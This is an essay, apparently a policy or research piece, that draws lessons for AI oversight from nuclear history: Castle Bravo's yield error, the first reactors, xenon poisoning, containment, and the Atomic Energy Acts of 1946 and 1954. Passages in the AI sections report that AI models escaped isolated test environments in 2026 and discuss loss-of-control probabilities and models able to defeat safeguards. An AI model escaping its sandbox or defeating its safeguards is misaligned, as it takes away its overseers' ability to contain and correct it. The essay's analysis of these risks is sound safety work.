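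By 1954 American physicists had computers, better measurements and years of experience with fusion. On 1 March they tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its fuel contained lithium, which has two common forms. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers expected lithium-7 to contribute nothing and removed much of it before the test. But fast neutrons in the explosion split the remaining lithium-7, producing tritium and another free neutron. According to Ord, the lithium-7 released more energy than the lithium-6 did.

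Sources differ slightly on the forecast yield. Ord gives 5 megatons, a caption in the *Bulletin*'s reprint of Bethe (1950), *The Hydrogen Bomb*, gives 6, and a newspaper report from April 1954, cited in an article hosted by the Future of Life Institute, gives 4 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Ord calls this "a minor international incident", which seems too mild.

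### When the calculation leaves something out

Frisch and Peierls had the right theory of the bomb but used a wrong value in it. A cautious scientist can manage this kind of uncertainty by replacing the doubtful value with the worst plausible one and checking whether the conclusion still holds, as LA-602 did with nitrogen.

The Castle Bravo forecast failed because it left out lithium-7's contribution to the yield. More careful measurements of lithium-6 would not have helped, and neither would a wider error range around the predicted yield, because every value in that range would have left out the same contribution. The three physicists acknowledged that their own calculation could also fail by omitting a process when they mentioned a "less simple" kind of burning.

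Some independent evidence suggested that the atmospheric calculations had not missed a process. Bethe pointed out in 1946 that the elements abundant in air and water are also abundant in stars, where they stay at enormous temperatures for billions of years. If any of them reacted easily, the stars would have used them up or would shine more brightly than they do. This check covers even reactions that nobody has thought of, a gap that LA-602 left open. Bethe called it supplementary evidence because astronomers' estimates of the temperatures inside stars also depended on theory.

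Ord uses Castle Bravo to question how far anyone should have trusted the ignition calculation. For a risk to all of humanity, he argues, the chance of a major calculation error should be below 1%, yet the same community of scientists made such an error in a similar problem that they had studied for much longer. In 2010 he and two colleagues examined the general difficulty. If a calculation gives a risk *p*, the chance that the calculation is wrong is *e*, and the chance of disaster if it is wrong is *q*, then

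total risk = (1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × *q*

Suppose a team calculates a risk *p* of three in a million, but there is a 1% chance *e* that it has made a serious mistake, and one such mistake in a thousand would hide a real disaster. The total risk is then about thirteen in a million, of which ten come from the possible mistake. Reducing *p* would hardly help. The team would have to get *e* below 0.3% before the calculated risk became the larger part.

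The risk of disaster cannot be lower than *e* × *q*, where *e* is the chance that the calculation is wrong and *q* is the chance that such a mistake leads to disaster. People sometimes shorten this to the claim that the risk cannot be lower than *e*, which is too strong because most mistakes do not lead to disaster. The limit is hard to apply because nobody can calculate *q* for a mistake that nobody has noticed.

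Ord's comparison is a little unfair to the ignition calculation, because the Castle Bravo team was trying to predict the yield accurately, while LA-602 was meant to overstate the danger. Still, an error of Castle Bravo's size would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. The atmosphere was safe mainly because no bomb could heat it to anywhere near the temperature at which the safety factor was that low.

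Ord thinks the project could also have asked one group, without giving up secrecy, to make the strongest possible case against testing, and another to analyse the problem without seeing the first answer. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, made a related complaint before the 1946 tests at Bikini. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but thought outsiders would find the argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe very weak.

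### Whether AI has a comparable theory

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek, the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT, proposes that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI.

No existing theory of AI could supply that number. The physicists of 1946 knew what air is made of, so they could list the reactions its nuclei might undergo and put an upper limit on how often each would happen. They could also use the conservation of energy to work out what ignition required. AI researchers can forecast a model's average performance from scaling laws, but they have no law for predicting a particular skill from that average, or for predicting what the model will do with a skill once it is connected to the internet and to other models. They also have no complete list of the ways in which people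 could lose control of AI.

They also have no natural evidence comparable to the stars, where nitrogen had been exposed to extreme heat for billions of years, because nothing has tested an AI system more capable than any yet built. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no such record exists for losing control of a highly capable AI. A Compton constant produced today would therefore be a summary of expert opinion. Such opinions are worth collecting, provided that nobody repeats the mistake of Buck's readers and takes them for the output of a calculation.

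The larger problem is *e*, the chance that the analysis has left something out. When OpenAI's experimental models got around their barriers in July 2026, the test's designers had presumably assumed that the isolation would hold. A risk estimate based on that assumption would have failed in the same way as the Castle Bravo forecast, however carefully OpenAI had measured the models' hacking skill.

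AI developers can still use the method of LA-602 for narrower questions. They can give a model every advantage, such as expert help, extra computing time and no safeguards, and test whether it still fails at an easy part of a dangerous task. If it does, they have fairly good evidence that it cannot do the whole task, even without a theory of intelligence. This argument no longer works once a model passes the easy part, and the strongest models already pass some of these tests. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold, which requires thinking of every way around them.

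A regulator could reasonably ask a developer for its argument without asking for the number. The developer would write down its assumptions, which of them were deliberately pessimistic, and what evidence would reveal a danger it had not listed. A second team, paid by someone else, would then attempt the same analysis without seeing the first. Independent checks of this kind on atmospheric ignition continued for three decades after Trinity. AI companies release new models every few months, so the second team would have to finish before the release for its answer to be useful.

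## The first reactors, built before their behaviour was fully known

Nobody can set off an atomic bomb a little at a time, so the physicists had to predict the Trinity test from theory and from experiments on the bomb's parts. They could build up a reactor in steps, adding small amounts of uranium and measuring the effect each time. Ord notes that every country in the wartime race started designing reactors before it had the idea of using them to make plutonium for a bomb.

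### A graphite pile in a squash court

By autumn 1942 the Manhattan Project was negotiating with DuPont to build plutonium plants, although no reactor had yet run. Fermi's team built the first one, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football stadium. It was a stack of graphite blocks about 20 feet tall, with lumps of uranium spaced through it. According to UChicago News' *First nuclear reactor, explained*, crews worked round the clock for two weeks to lay its 57 layers. OSTI's *CP-1 Critical* notes that the pile had no radiation shielding or cooling. It could run without them because Fermi planned to keep the power very low. According to the Smyth Report, it reached only half a watt on its first day.

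The project had planned to build the pile at Argonne, outside the city. *Chicago Pile 1*, an encyclopaedia article, says that labour disputes delayed the building there, which was due to be ready by 20 October. In early November Fermi suggested the stadium instead. Compton agreed because Fermi had convinced him that the calculations ruled out a runaway reaction. Compton later said that he had not told the university's president, and nobody notified the mayor. The Atomic Energy Commission's official historians, quoted by OSTI, called it "a possibly catastrophic experiment in one of the most densely populated areas" of the country.

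"Catastrophic" is probably too strong a word for the risk to the city. A pile that has never run contains almost none of the radioactive fission products that make a reactor accident dangerous over a wide area, so a runaway reaction would mainly have threatened people in or near the building. But Compton was relying on the calculations of the man who wanted to run the experiment, and a construction delay was a poor reason to move it into a city of more than three million people.

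Fermi had unusually good evidence. The project had already built 30 experimental piles too small to sustain a reaction, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). In such a pile *k* is below 1, and the number of neutrons settles at about 1/(1 − *k*) times the number that stray fissions supply. At *k* = 0.9 that is 10 times, and at 0.99 it is 100 times. Because the count rises steeply near the critical point, the physicists could tell when they were approaching it. While building Chicago Pile-1, they learned it would become critical at a smaller size than designed. Days before they finished, Fermi could predict almost to the exact brick when that would happen.

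On 2 December George Weil, a young physicist, pulled a control rod out of the pile in steps of a foot or less. Each time, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. In mid-afternoon he pulled the rod out another foot, and this time the count kept climbing. Fermi stopped the reaction at 3:53. The Energy Department's main account gives its length as 28 minutes, but a footnote puts the start 11 minutes later, which would make it 17 minutes.

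The team had several ways to stop the pile, all using cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Weil could push his rod back in, and other rods would enter automatically if the neutron count got too high. A weighted emergency rod hung from a rope, and Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut the rope with an axe. He later said he had felt "silly as hell", according to Argonne National Laboratory. Three more men waited above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution. A broken motor could disable one of them without affecting the axe or the solution. The automatic system operated once, just before lunch, because someone had set its limit too low.

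### Why there was time to react

Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont engineer who watched the experiment, recalled in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Chicago Pile-1* that "it became obvious very quickly that it was going to be controlled". The reaction was controllable mainly because of delayed neutrons. Without them, the man standing by with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency control rod might have been far too slow.

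If *ℓ* is the average time between one generation of neutrons and the next, the power of a reactor slightly above critical grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, in a time

*T* = *ℓ* / (*k* − 1)

Most neutrons, known as prompt neutrons, emerge at the instant of fission. In a large graphite reactor, a prompt neutron takes about 0.001 seconds to slow down and split another nucleus. If *k* were 1.001 and all the neutrons were prompt, *T* would be 0.001/0.001, or 1 second, and power would grow about 22,000-fold in ten seconds.

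For uranium-235, however, about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge late, by about 12 seconds on average. They raise the average generation time to 0.001 + 0.0065 × 12, or about 0.08 seconds. *T* is then 0.08/0.001, or 80 seconds, and in ten seconds power grows by only 13%. (This average is slightly too generous, because some delayed neutrons emerge much sooner than others. Treating them separately gives a little under a minute.)

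Delayed neutrons give this protection only while the reaction depends on them. Once *k* rises above roughly 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth alone. *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a 1955 paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller, members of the US government's reactor safety committee, calculates that if *k* exceeds that limit by 0.01 in a large reactor, power grows a thousandfold in 0.7 seconds. Designers therefore had to restrict how much *k* could rise and how quickly, for example by making the rods slow to withdraw and quick to insert.

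The physicists knew nearly four years before Fermi ran the pile that delayed neutrons could make a reactor respond slowly enough for people to control it. The Washington group had reported these neutrons in February 1939, in the announcement that Szilard considered harmless.

### The shutdown at Hanford

After Chicago Pile-1, the project built a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, which began making plutonium in November 1943, and then the B Reactor at Hanford. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor* gives its planned output as 250 megawatts, 500 million times what Chicago Pile-1 produced on its first day. DuPont began building the B Reactor in October 1943, before the pilot reactor had started, and it first sustained a chain reaction on 26 September 1944, according to the National Park Service's *Hanford*.

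The next day the reactor shut itself down. "The reactor went dead, just plain dead!" the physicist Leona Woods Marshall recalls in Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. Some hours later it could run again, but then it shut down again. Greenewalt plotted the readings that night and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay, as he explains in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*. The physicist John Wheeler worked out from the timing that one substance must be decaying into another that absorbed neutrons. He recalled looking at a chart of atomic nuclei and finding that iodine and xenon fitted perfectly.

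The absorber was xenon-135. Physicists use a unit called the barn to measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons, and the highest value known at the time was about 50,000 barns. The figure for xenon-135 is about 3.5 million, according to the Nuclear Museum. Wheeler had warned that some fission product might poison the reaction, but nobody had predicted one 70 times stronger than any known absorber.

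The earlier reactors had shown almost no sign of the xenon effect. About 6% of fissions produce iodine-135, which decays into xenon with a half-life of about seven hours. The xenon has a half-life of about nine hours. At low power there is little xenon, and most of it decays before it absorbs a neutron. The effect therefore becomes large only at high power, and the physicists could have run Chicago Pile-1 for months without noticing it.

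The B Reactor's first design had 1,500 tubes for uranium, but DuPont had built the reactor with 2,004, despite complaints from some scientists that the company was too cautious. Filling the extra tubes with uranium raised *k* enough to overcome the xenon, and Gosling writes that workers removed the first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day.

The DuPont engineer George Graves usually gets credit for the spare tubes, but the accounts conflict. *The Control Room* includes a story that Fermi thought 1,500 tubes were enough. A letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-up* reports that Fermi was the first to suggest 2,004 and that Graves made the decision. The letter explains that the smaller design dated from spring 1942, when uranium was so scarce that Compton had limited the designers to 200 tons. The scientists may therefore have been less careless than the usual story implies.

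The spare tubes were enough partly because xenon poisoning is limited while a reactor runs. Fewer than 7 fissions in 100 produce a xenon-135 atom, and each atom stops being a strong absorber once it has captured a neutron. Xenon can therefore absorb at most about 0.07 of the 2.5 neutrons from an average fission, or under 3%. The poisoning also did not damage the reactor, so the physicists had time to find the cause.

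Extra fuel would have made things worse if the unknown effect had sped the reaction up. McCullough and his colleagues call a reactor autocatalytic if a rise in power increases *k*, which makes power rise faster still. Designers need spare capacity to absorb neutrons to guard against an unexpected effect like this. Margin helps only if designers correctly guess which quantity might run short, and DuPont was able to do this partly because Wheeler had already identified the kind of problem to expect.

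### From distance to containment

After the war the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's reactors, and in June 1947 it created a Reactor Safeguard Committee with Teller as chairman. The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show how they would prevent it. The committee then tried to think of a worse one. An engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should come from experience, although there was very little at the time, and resigned after the first meeting.

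The committee also wanted to keep people away from reactors. By 1948 it had worked out a rule, which it set out in a 1950 report:

exclusion distance in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

The rule assumed that half of the reactor's fission products escaped in a cloud and that someone at the boundary received 300 roentgens, a dose large enough to kill some people. For a reactor of 3,000 megawatts, or 3 million kilowatts, the square root of the power in kilowatts is about 1,732 and the distance is about 17 miles.

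| Reactor | Thermal power | Exclusion distance | Area inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reactor | 10 megawatts | 1 mile | 3 square miles |
| Hanford's B Reactor | 250 megawatts | 5 miles | 79 square miles |
| Large modern power reactor | 3,000 megawatts | 17.3 miles | 942 square miles |

The last area is about three times that of New York City. Power companies wanted to build near their customers to save on transmission lines, and they could hardly keep that much land empty. The formula also left out the danger of a runaway reaction, because it was based on how much radioactive material builds up during normal running. For Chicago Pile-1 at half a watt, it would have given an exclusion distance of 14 inches.

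Containment offered a way to build reactors closer to populated areas. McCullough and colleagues calculated that a day after shutdown, a 250-megawatt reactor still holds as much radioactivity as about 300 tons of radium. The fission products also keep producing heat, at about 7% of normal power one second after shutdown and 0.7% a day later, so the fuel can melt after the chain reaction has stopped. But they expected even a runaway reaction to do little mechanical damage outside the reactor's shield, and concluded that a gas-tight building could contain most of what escaped.

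General Electric had already set the precedent by enclosing a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell. Alco Products' *Hazards Summary Report for the Army Package Power Reactor* (1955) calls containment of the utmost importance for a reactor near Washington. In *Determination of Reactor Exclusion Radii*, a letter to the commission's chairman, McCullough (1958) wrote that builders put containment vessels around power reactors "because adequate exclusion distances are not feasible". He admitted that engineered protections were not strictly equivalent to distance.

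Containment buildings greatly reduced the land a reactor's owner had to control. A draft table from the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission gives a 1,500-megawatt reactor an exclusion distance of 0.7 miles, compared with 12 under the old formula. But the draft still required an evacuation zone reaching 13.3 miles and a distance of at least 17.7 miles to the nearest city. The shorter exclusion distance depended on the building staying intact in the worst accident regulators considered credible, and they could never be sure they had thought of every accident.

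### Small steps, margin and isolation for AI

Judging by the early reactors, AI developers should start small, leave a margin for surprises and isolate a system until they understand it. These precautions are sensible, but they worked in 1942 partly because of physical facts that may have no equivalent in AI.

AI has no known counterpart to delayed neutrons. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so a developer has time to pause and test it, but once the model is running, it can take many actions before anyone reviews the first. Developers can slow it down by requiring human approval or limiting its speed. These measures resemble Weil's control rod more than delayed neutrons, because people have to install them and can remove them, and a company competing on speed has a reason to remove them. Developers also lack anything like Fermi's neutron count, which rose in a known way as the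 pile approached the critical point.

Power level has two partial counterparts in AI. One is the computing power used to train or run a model, which developers can measure, although equal amounts do not imply equal danger. The other is how many copies of a model run and what they have permission to do. A developer can release a model to a few users without internet access and expand from there, much as Weil withdrew his rod in steps. This would catch many problems, but some may appear only at scale, as xenon's effect on the reactor did. Thousands of copies working together may behave in ways that a test of ten would not reveal, so a good result at one scale justifies only the next step up.

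The margin also has to suit the kind of surprise. A surprise at Hanford reduced the reactor's output, and spare fuel made up the loss. The surprises that worry AI regulators are mostly unexpected abilities, which are closer to an unexpected rise in *k*. The useful margin is then in the safeguards, such as much narrower permissions than the tests seem to justify and a way to shut the system down that does not depend on the system itself.

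Distance is the weakest of the three comparisons. A radioactive cloud thins as it spreads, but a copy of a model or malicious code works equally well at any distance. Containment is a closer match, because developers test models inside isolated computer environments. Engineers could estimate the greatest pressure an accident would put on a steel vessel, build the vessel to withstand several times that pressure, and measure how much it leaked. How secure a computer environment must be depends partly on the model's ability to find flaws in it, which can grow with each new model.

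In 2026 AI models got out of such environments more than once. These failures are no more a reason to give up isolation than a leaking vessel would be a reason to build reactors without one. But an environment that held the last model may not hold the next, so developers should test it again against the new model's abilities before relying on it. McCullough and colleagues warned in 1955 that any safety system "can be defeated by a great enough fool", and AI developers also have to plan for a model capable of defeating the system itself.

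## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the forecasts it was written on

When the war ended, the Army still held the Hanford reactors and the Oak Ridge plants under wartime powers, and Congress had to decide who would run them in peacetime. President Truman asked for a law on 3 October 1945, eight weeks after Hiroshima. In his message, which the Truman Library reprints, he wrote that atomic energy might prove "more revolutionary in the development of human society" than the wheel, metals or the steam engine, and that it was "too revolutionary to consider in the framework of old ideas". The request was also urgent because many of the Manhattan Project's scientists and engineers were preparing to leave, largely due to uncertainty about the government's plans.

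Truman expected atomic energy to become what we would now call a general-purpose technology, and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* shows that Congress did too. Its opening section calls the bomb's military significance "evident" but says that the social, political and economic effects of civilian use "cannot now be determined". It therefore expects any law on the subject to need revising from time to time, and an AI bill today could open with much the same statement.

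### The Army's bill and McMahon's

Kenneth Royall, an Army general, and William Marbury, a civilian lawyer, wrote the first bill for the War Department from an earlier draft by Bush and Conant, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945. It would have given a commission of soldiers and civilians control of all atomic energy, with up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). Groves, Bush and Conant told the House that only such sweeping powers could prevent misuse.

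Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. They objected to military control. They also wanted to exchange information freely again, according to Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that had enriched uranium. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

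Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, took over the subject as chairman of a special committee. The committee met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, which would have restricted related technical information but left basic science free. The witness W. H. Davis warned the committee that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and the senators never found a workable line between them.

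They had the same trouble separating peaceful uses from military ones. Johnson remarked in January 1946 that he could not recall any scientist who thought the two could be separated. Witnesses had told him that a country using uranium for power was about 75% of the way to a weapon. Groves had testified that the hardest part of the wartime project was getting the uranium or plutonium, and the project's accounts bear this out. These were probably the best forecasts in the hearings, because the overlap between power and weapons still worries governments.

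Szilard told the committee that secrecy had delayed the bomb. He argued that British scientists had been the first to realise a uranium bomb was practical because they could discuss their work with each other. If Americans had been as free to do so in 1940, he said, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Szilard had resented compartmentalisation for years and nobody can test his claim, but he was right that secrecy can weaken a country's security as well as protect it. Congress moved towards tighter secrecy after news of Soviet spying on atomic work broke early in 1946.

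| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's first bill, December 1945 | Act as signed, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Soldiers and civilians | Full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians, with a military liaison committee |
| Information | Strict secrecy | Basic science free, technical information restricted | Nearly all atomic energy information restricted |
| Longest sentence for breaking secrecy | Ten years | | Death, if the jury recommended it and the offender meant to injure the United States |

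Groves disliked McMahon's bill, partly because it put civilians in charge of finished bombs. He lost that argument in 1946, but The President and the Bomb notes that the military got custody of nearly the whole stockpile from Eisenhower's presidency onward. Groves did better on secrecy in the 1946 law itself. Scientists had helped defeat an earlier bill that set ten-year sentences for secrecy violations, but the law Congress passed instead allowed the death penalty for them.

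### Ownership, patents and secrets

Truman had asked for the government to be the only owner and producer of fissile material, according to a summary in his *Confidential File*, and the Act granted this. All fissile material in the country became the property of the new Atomic Energy Commission, including any produced later. A private laboratory that lawfully produced some would receive compensation but could not own it. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but anyone who moved it after mining needed a licence.

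The patent rules caused the most bitter fight. James Newman and Byron Miller, who had both worked on McMahon's bill, wrote that security and private property ["collided head-on"]. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and paid the owners of existing ones. It left patents on civilian inventions in place, but if the commission declared that one affected the public interest, licensed companies could use the invention for a reasonable royalty without the owner's consent.

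Congress called the secret information Restricted Data and defined it as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The commission could release whatever it judged harmless. Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it or writes it down, so officials describe it as "born classified". Under other American secrecy rules, an official has to decide that a document is secret. The rule also covers people who have never worked for the government, so a physicist working alone could, in theory, write a paper that she was not allowed to keep.

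### The report required by section 7

Section 7 of the Act dealt with civilian uses that nobody could yet describe. Once the commission decided that a use had practical value, it had to send the president a report with all the facts, an estimate of the "social, political, economic, and international effects", and any new laws it recommended. The president then had to send the report to Congress with his own recommendations. The commission could license the use only after Congress had held the report for 90 days while in session, and only if Congress had not forbidden the use.

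Safety is not among the effects listed in section 7, although the encyclopaedia article *Atomic Energy Acts* describes the 90 days as a time to review economic and safety implications. Congress dealt with safety separately, by requiring licence holders to meet the commission's safety standards. Licences also had to expire after a set period, and the commission had to refuse or restrict any that might create a monopoly.

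Congress had written a careful procedure for unknown civilian uses, but it left out the most important one, commercial nuclear power. Section 7 did not allow a licence for any private activity that produced fissile material as a by-product, and a uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium whenever it runs. The commission could sell spare power from its own reactors, but however thorough its report, it could not license a company to own an ordinary nuclear power station.

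### Predictions for the atomic age

The most famous forecast about atomic energy came from Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, who predicted in a 1954 speech to science writers that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Defenders of nuclear power have argued that he meant fusion, on which the commission had a secret programme. In NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock finds no support for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), and he repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it. When he announced the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

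Wellock also shows that the power industry did not believe Strauss. The head of an electric company in Cleveland called the idea a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the station, the wires and the staff. Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, since "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions", but the commission was soon making predictions of its own.

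| Forecast or programme | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Strauss, 1954: electricity too cheap to meter within a generation or so | American households paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2000 |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, studied from 1946 | President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after about $1 billion |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas, from 1957 | 27 American tests and no commercial use |
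| Atomic Energy Commission, 1962: about half of US electricity from nuclear power by 2000 | About 20% |
| Atomic Energy Commission, early 1970s: about 1,000 US reactors by 2000 | 104 |

The aircraft failed mainly because of the weight of the shielding needed to protect the crew from the reactor. In the 1950s a converted bomber made 47 flights with a working reactor on board to test the shielding, but the reactor never drove the engines. The explosions did move earth. One in Nevada in 1962 left a crater almost 400 metres wide, but it also spread fallout, and gas released by later blasts was radioactive.

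The forecast from the early 1970s was much further off than the one from 1962, although the commission had ten more years of experience. Utilities were ordering reactors at a record rate, which made steep growth look normal. American electricity use had also been growing by about 7% a year. At that rate it would have increased sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it only about doubled. Slower demand could explain a factor of three in the forecast's nearly tenfold error, even if the commission made no mistake about reactors. Forecasts of AI's effects could go wrong in the same way, because they depend on what customers want as well as on what the models can do.

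Most of these predictions came after the 1946 Act, so they cannot have shaped it. The Act itself contains no figures. The predictions show how long officials went on expecting the "profound changes in our present way of life" that Congress had anticipated. Some expectations were sound, and the Navy launched a nuclear submarine in January 1954, but fission never spread through the economy as steam had.

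### What changed in 1954 and what stayed

Congress kept its promise to revise the law. The list of statutes in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015) suggests that Congress amended the 1946 Act almost every year until 1954. In 1951 it allowed the government to share some reactor information with other countries. By early 1954 the commission had approved twelve groups of companies to study reactor technology, according to *Part IV*, a status report on reactor development.

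On 17 February 1954 President Eisenhower asked for two main changes to the law, as the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Atom Laws* reported that day. He wanted to tell allies more about atomic weapons and give private industry a larger role. When he signed the new Act that August, he said that great progress over eight years had made the old law out of date. The new Act let companies own reactors under licence and required the commission to regulate their safety. The commission also had to review its secrets continuously and release any whose publication posed no "undue risk", an easier test to meet than the old one, which ruled out any adverse effect on security.

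In 1946 Congress had assumed that helping another country build a reactor meant helping it build a bomb. In 1954 it accepted that risk and relied on safeguards (accounting and inspection) to keep nuclear material out of weapons.

Government ownership of fissile material lasted another ten years. Until 1964, companies that owned reactors could only lease the enriched uranium inside them. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, as amended to July 2024, still contains Restricted Data, along with special rules for inventions relating to atomic weapons.

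Congress wrote the secrecy rule when almost all American atomic research took place inside government projects, and it hoped to protect an American lead. Groves had thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but it built one within four years of Hiroshima. Truman had warned in his message to Congress that the basic theory was already widely known and that foreign scientists could catch up.

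The rule fitted private research badly. In 1950 the commission made *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their research on centrifuges, and they did. In 1979 the government won an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Some secrets about weapons still deserve protection, but treating every new fact in the field as the government's own did not work.

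The difference between the two provisions probably had more to do with politics than with evidence. Companies wanted reactors and pressed Congress to change the ownership rules. Hardly anyone with comparable influence stood to gain from narrowing the definition of Restricted Data. A promise to revise a law therefore tends to be kept mainly for the parts that an organised group wants to change.

### A law for AI on the wrong trajectory

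In 1946 Congress expected too much of civilian atomic energy and too little of foreign weapon-builders. AI legislation could err in both ways too. Legislators who expect AI to transform everything within a few years might nationalise the largest models or make research on them "born classified", and then find these powers hard to remove if progress slowed. Because private companies already do most AI research, such a secrecy rule would immediately face the problem raised by the *Progressive* case.

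Legislators can also write today's technology into the law. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This is a sensible proxy if a model's abilities come mainly from training, but it works less well if developers add abilities by giving the finished model more computing time, as OpenAI did with o3. The European Commission can change the threshold and add other criteria without a new law, which is an improvement on only admitting that the law will need revision.

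The section 7 report is the most attractive part of the 1946 Act as a model for regulating AI. Congress required officials who knew the technology to estimate the effects of a use when it became practical, and gave itself time to act on the estimate, so it did not have to foresee every use. This is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because Congress gets the information before firms depend on the new use. If Congress did nothing, the use was allowed, so a deadlocked legislature could not block it for ever.

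But the procedure depended on the government's monopoly. Nobody could start a civilian nuclear business during the 90 days, because nobody could legally get the material. AI companies already sell their models to millions of people, so a report on AI in medicine or teaching would come after people had started using it there. A new law could require an advance report only for steps that the government can still delay, such as giving an AI system control of part of the power grid.

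The timing would also be awkward, because the 90 days did not run during long adjournments. If Congress adjourned from August to the end of the year, the waiting period for a report filed on 1 July would not end until early March. An AI developer might have replaced the model twice by then. Reports on kinds of use, such as running power grids, would stay relevant longer than reports on particular models.

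Secrecy would have weakened the reports too. The Act also required half-yearly accounts to Congress, and in one of them the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1947) said that it could not discuss several important parts of its programme in public. It discussed them instead with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, eighteen members of Congress whom the Act entitled to full information. An AI regulator that relied on companies' trade secrets would need a similar arrangement, and outsiders would have trouble checking its estimates.

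Those estimates might also be badly wrong. Under Strauss, the commission could easily have written a section 7 report on power reactors that promised cheap electricity for all, and Congress had not asked for a second report to compare the promise with the result. An AI law could require a second report after three years and set an expiry date for any legal power that rests on a forecast. Supporters of a secrecy rule would then have to defend it again with newer evidence, which nobody has had to do for Restricted Data since 1946.

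## Licensing power reactors, and proposals to license AI the same way

Under the 1954 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to persuade companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe, while it went on making weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how these jobs came into conflict over the next twenty years. The system that eventually emerged required a licence before operation, a written safety analysis and insurance, and it set a numerical goal for risk. People have proposed all four for AI.

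At first the AEC struggled to persuade utilities to build reactors. They were curious about nuclear power but doubted that it would make money soon, and in 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that unnecessary regulation would end the technology before it was established. The AEC therefore licensed reactors in two steps. It issued a construction permit once it had "reasonable assurance" that a plant could run without undue risk to the public, and an operating licence after the company had built the plant and answered the remaining safety questions. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application.

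In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fissile material than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The outside experts reported privately that too little was known to be sure it could run there safely. Before the AEC had decided, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a permit, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue one on such evidence, but said waiting might delay a very important programme. The AEC also refused to show the governor of Michigan the experts' report.

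The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Five years later, a metal plate that the builders had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

Congress responded to the dispute in 1957 by giving the expert committee legal standing, making its reports on licences public and requiring a hearing on every application. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

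### An accident estimate and an insurance limit

Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than any other American industry could get, but far less than a bad accident might cost. General Electric threatened to stop work on a power station in Illinois unless the government covered more.

That year the AEC published its first estimate of what a bad accident might do, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740. It assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat and calculated the effects of the worst possible accident. These were up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The AEC had no way to calculate how likely this was, so it polled experts. American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The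 Reactor Safety Study* puts their answer at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC conceded that nobody knew the exact probability or ever would.

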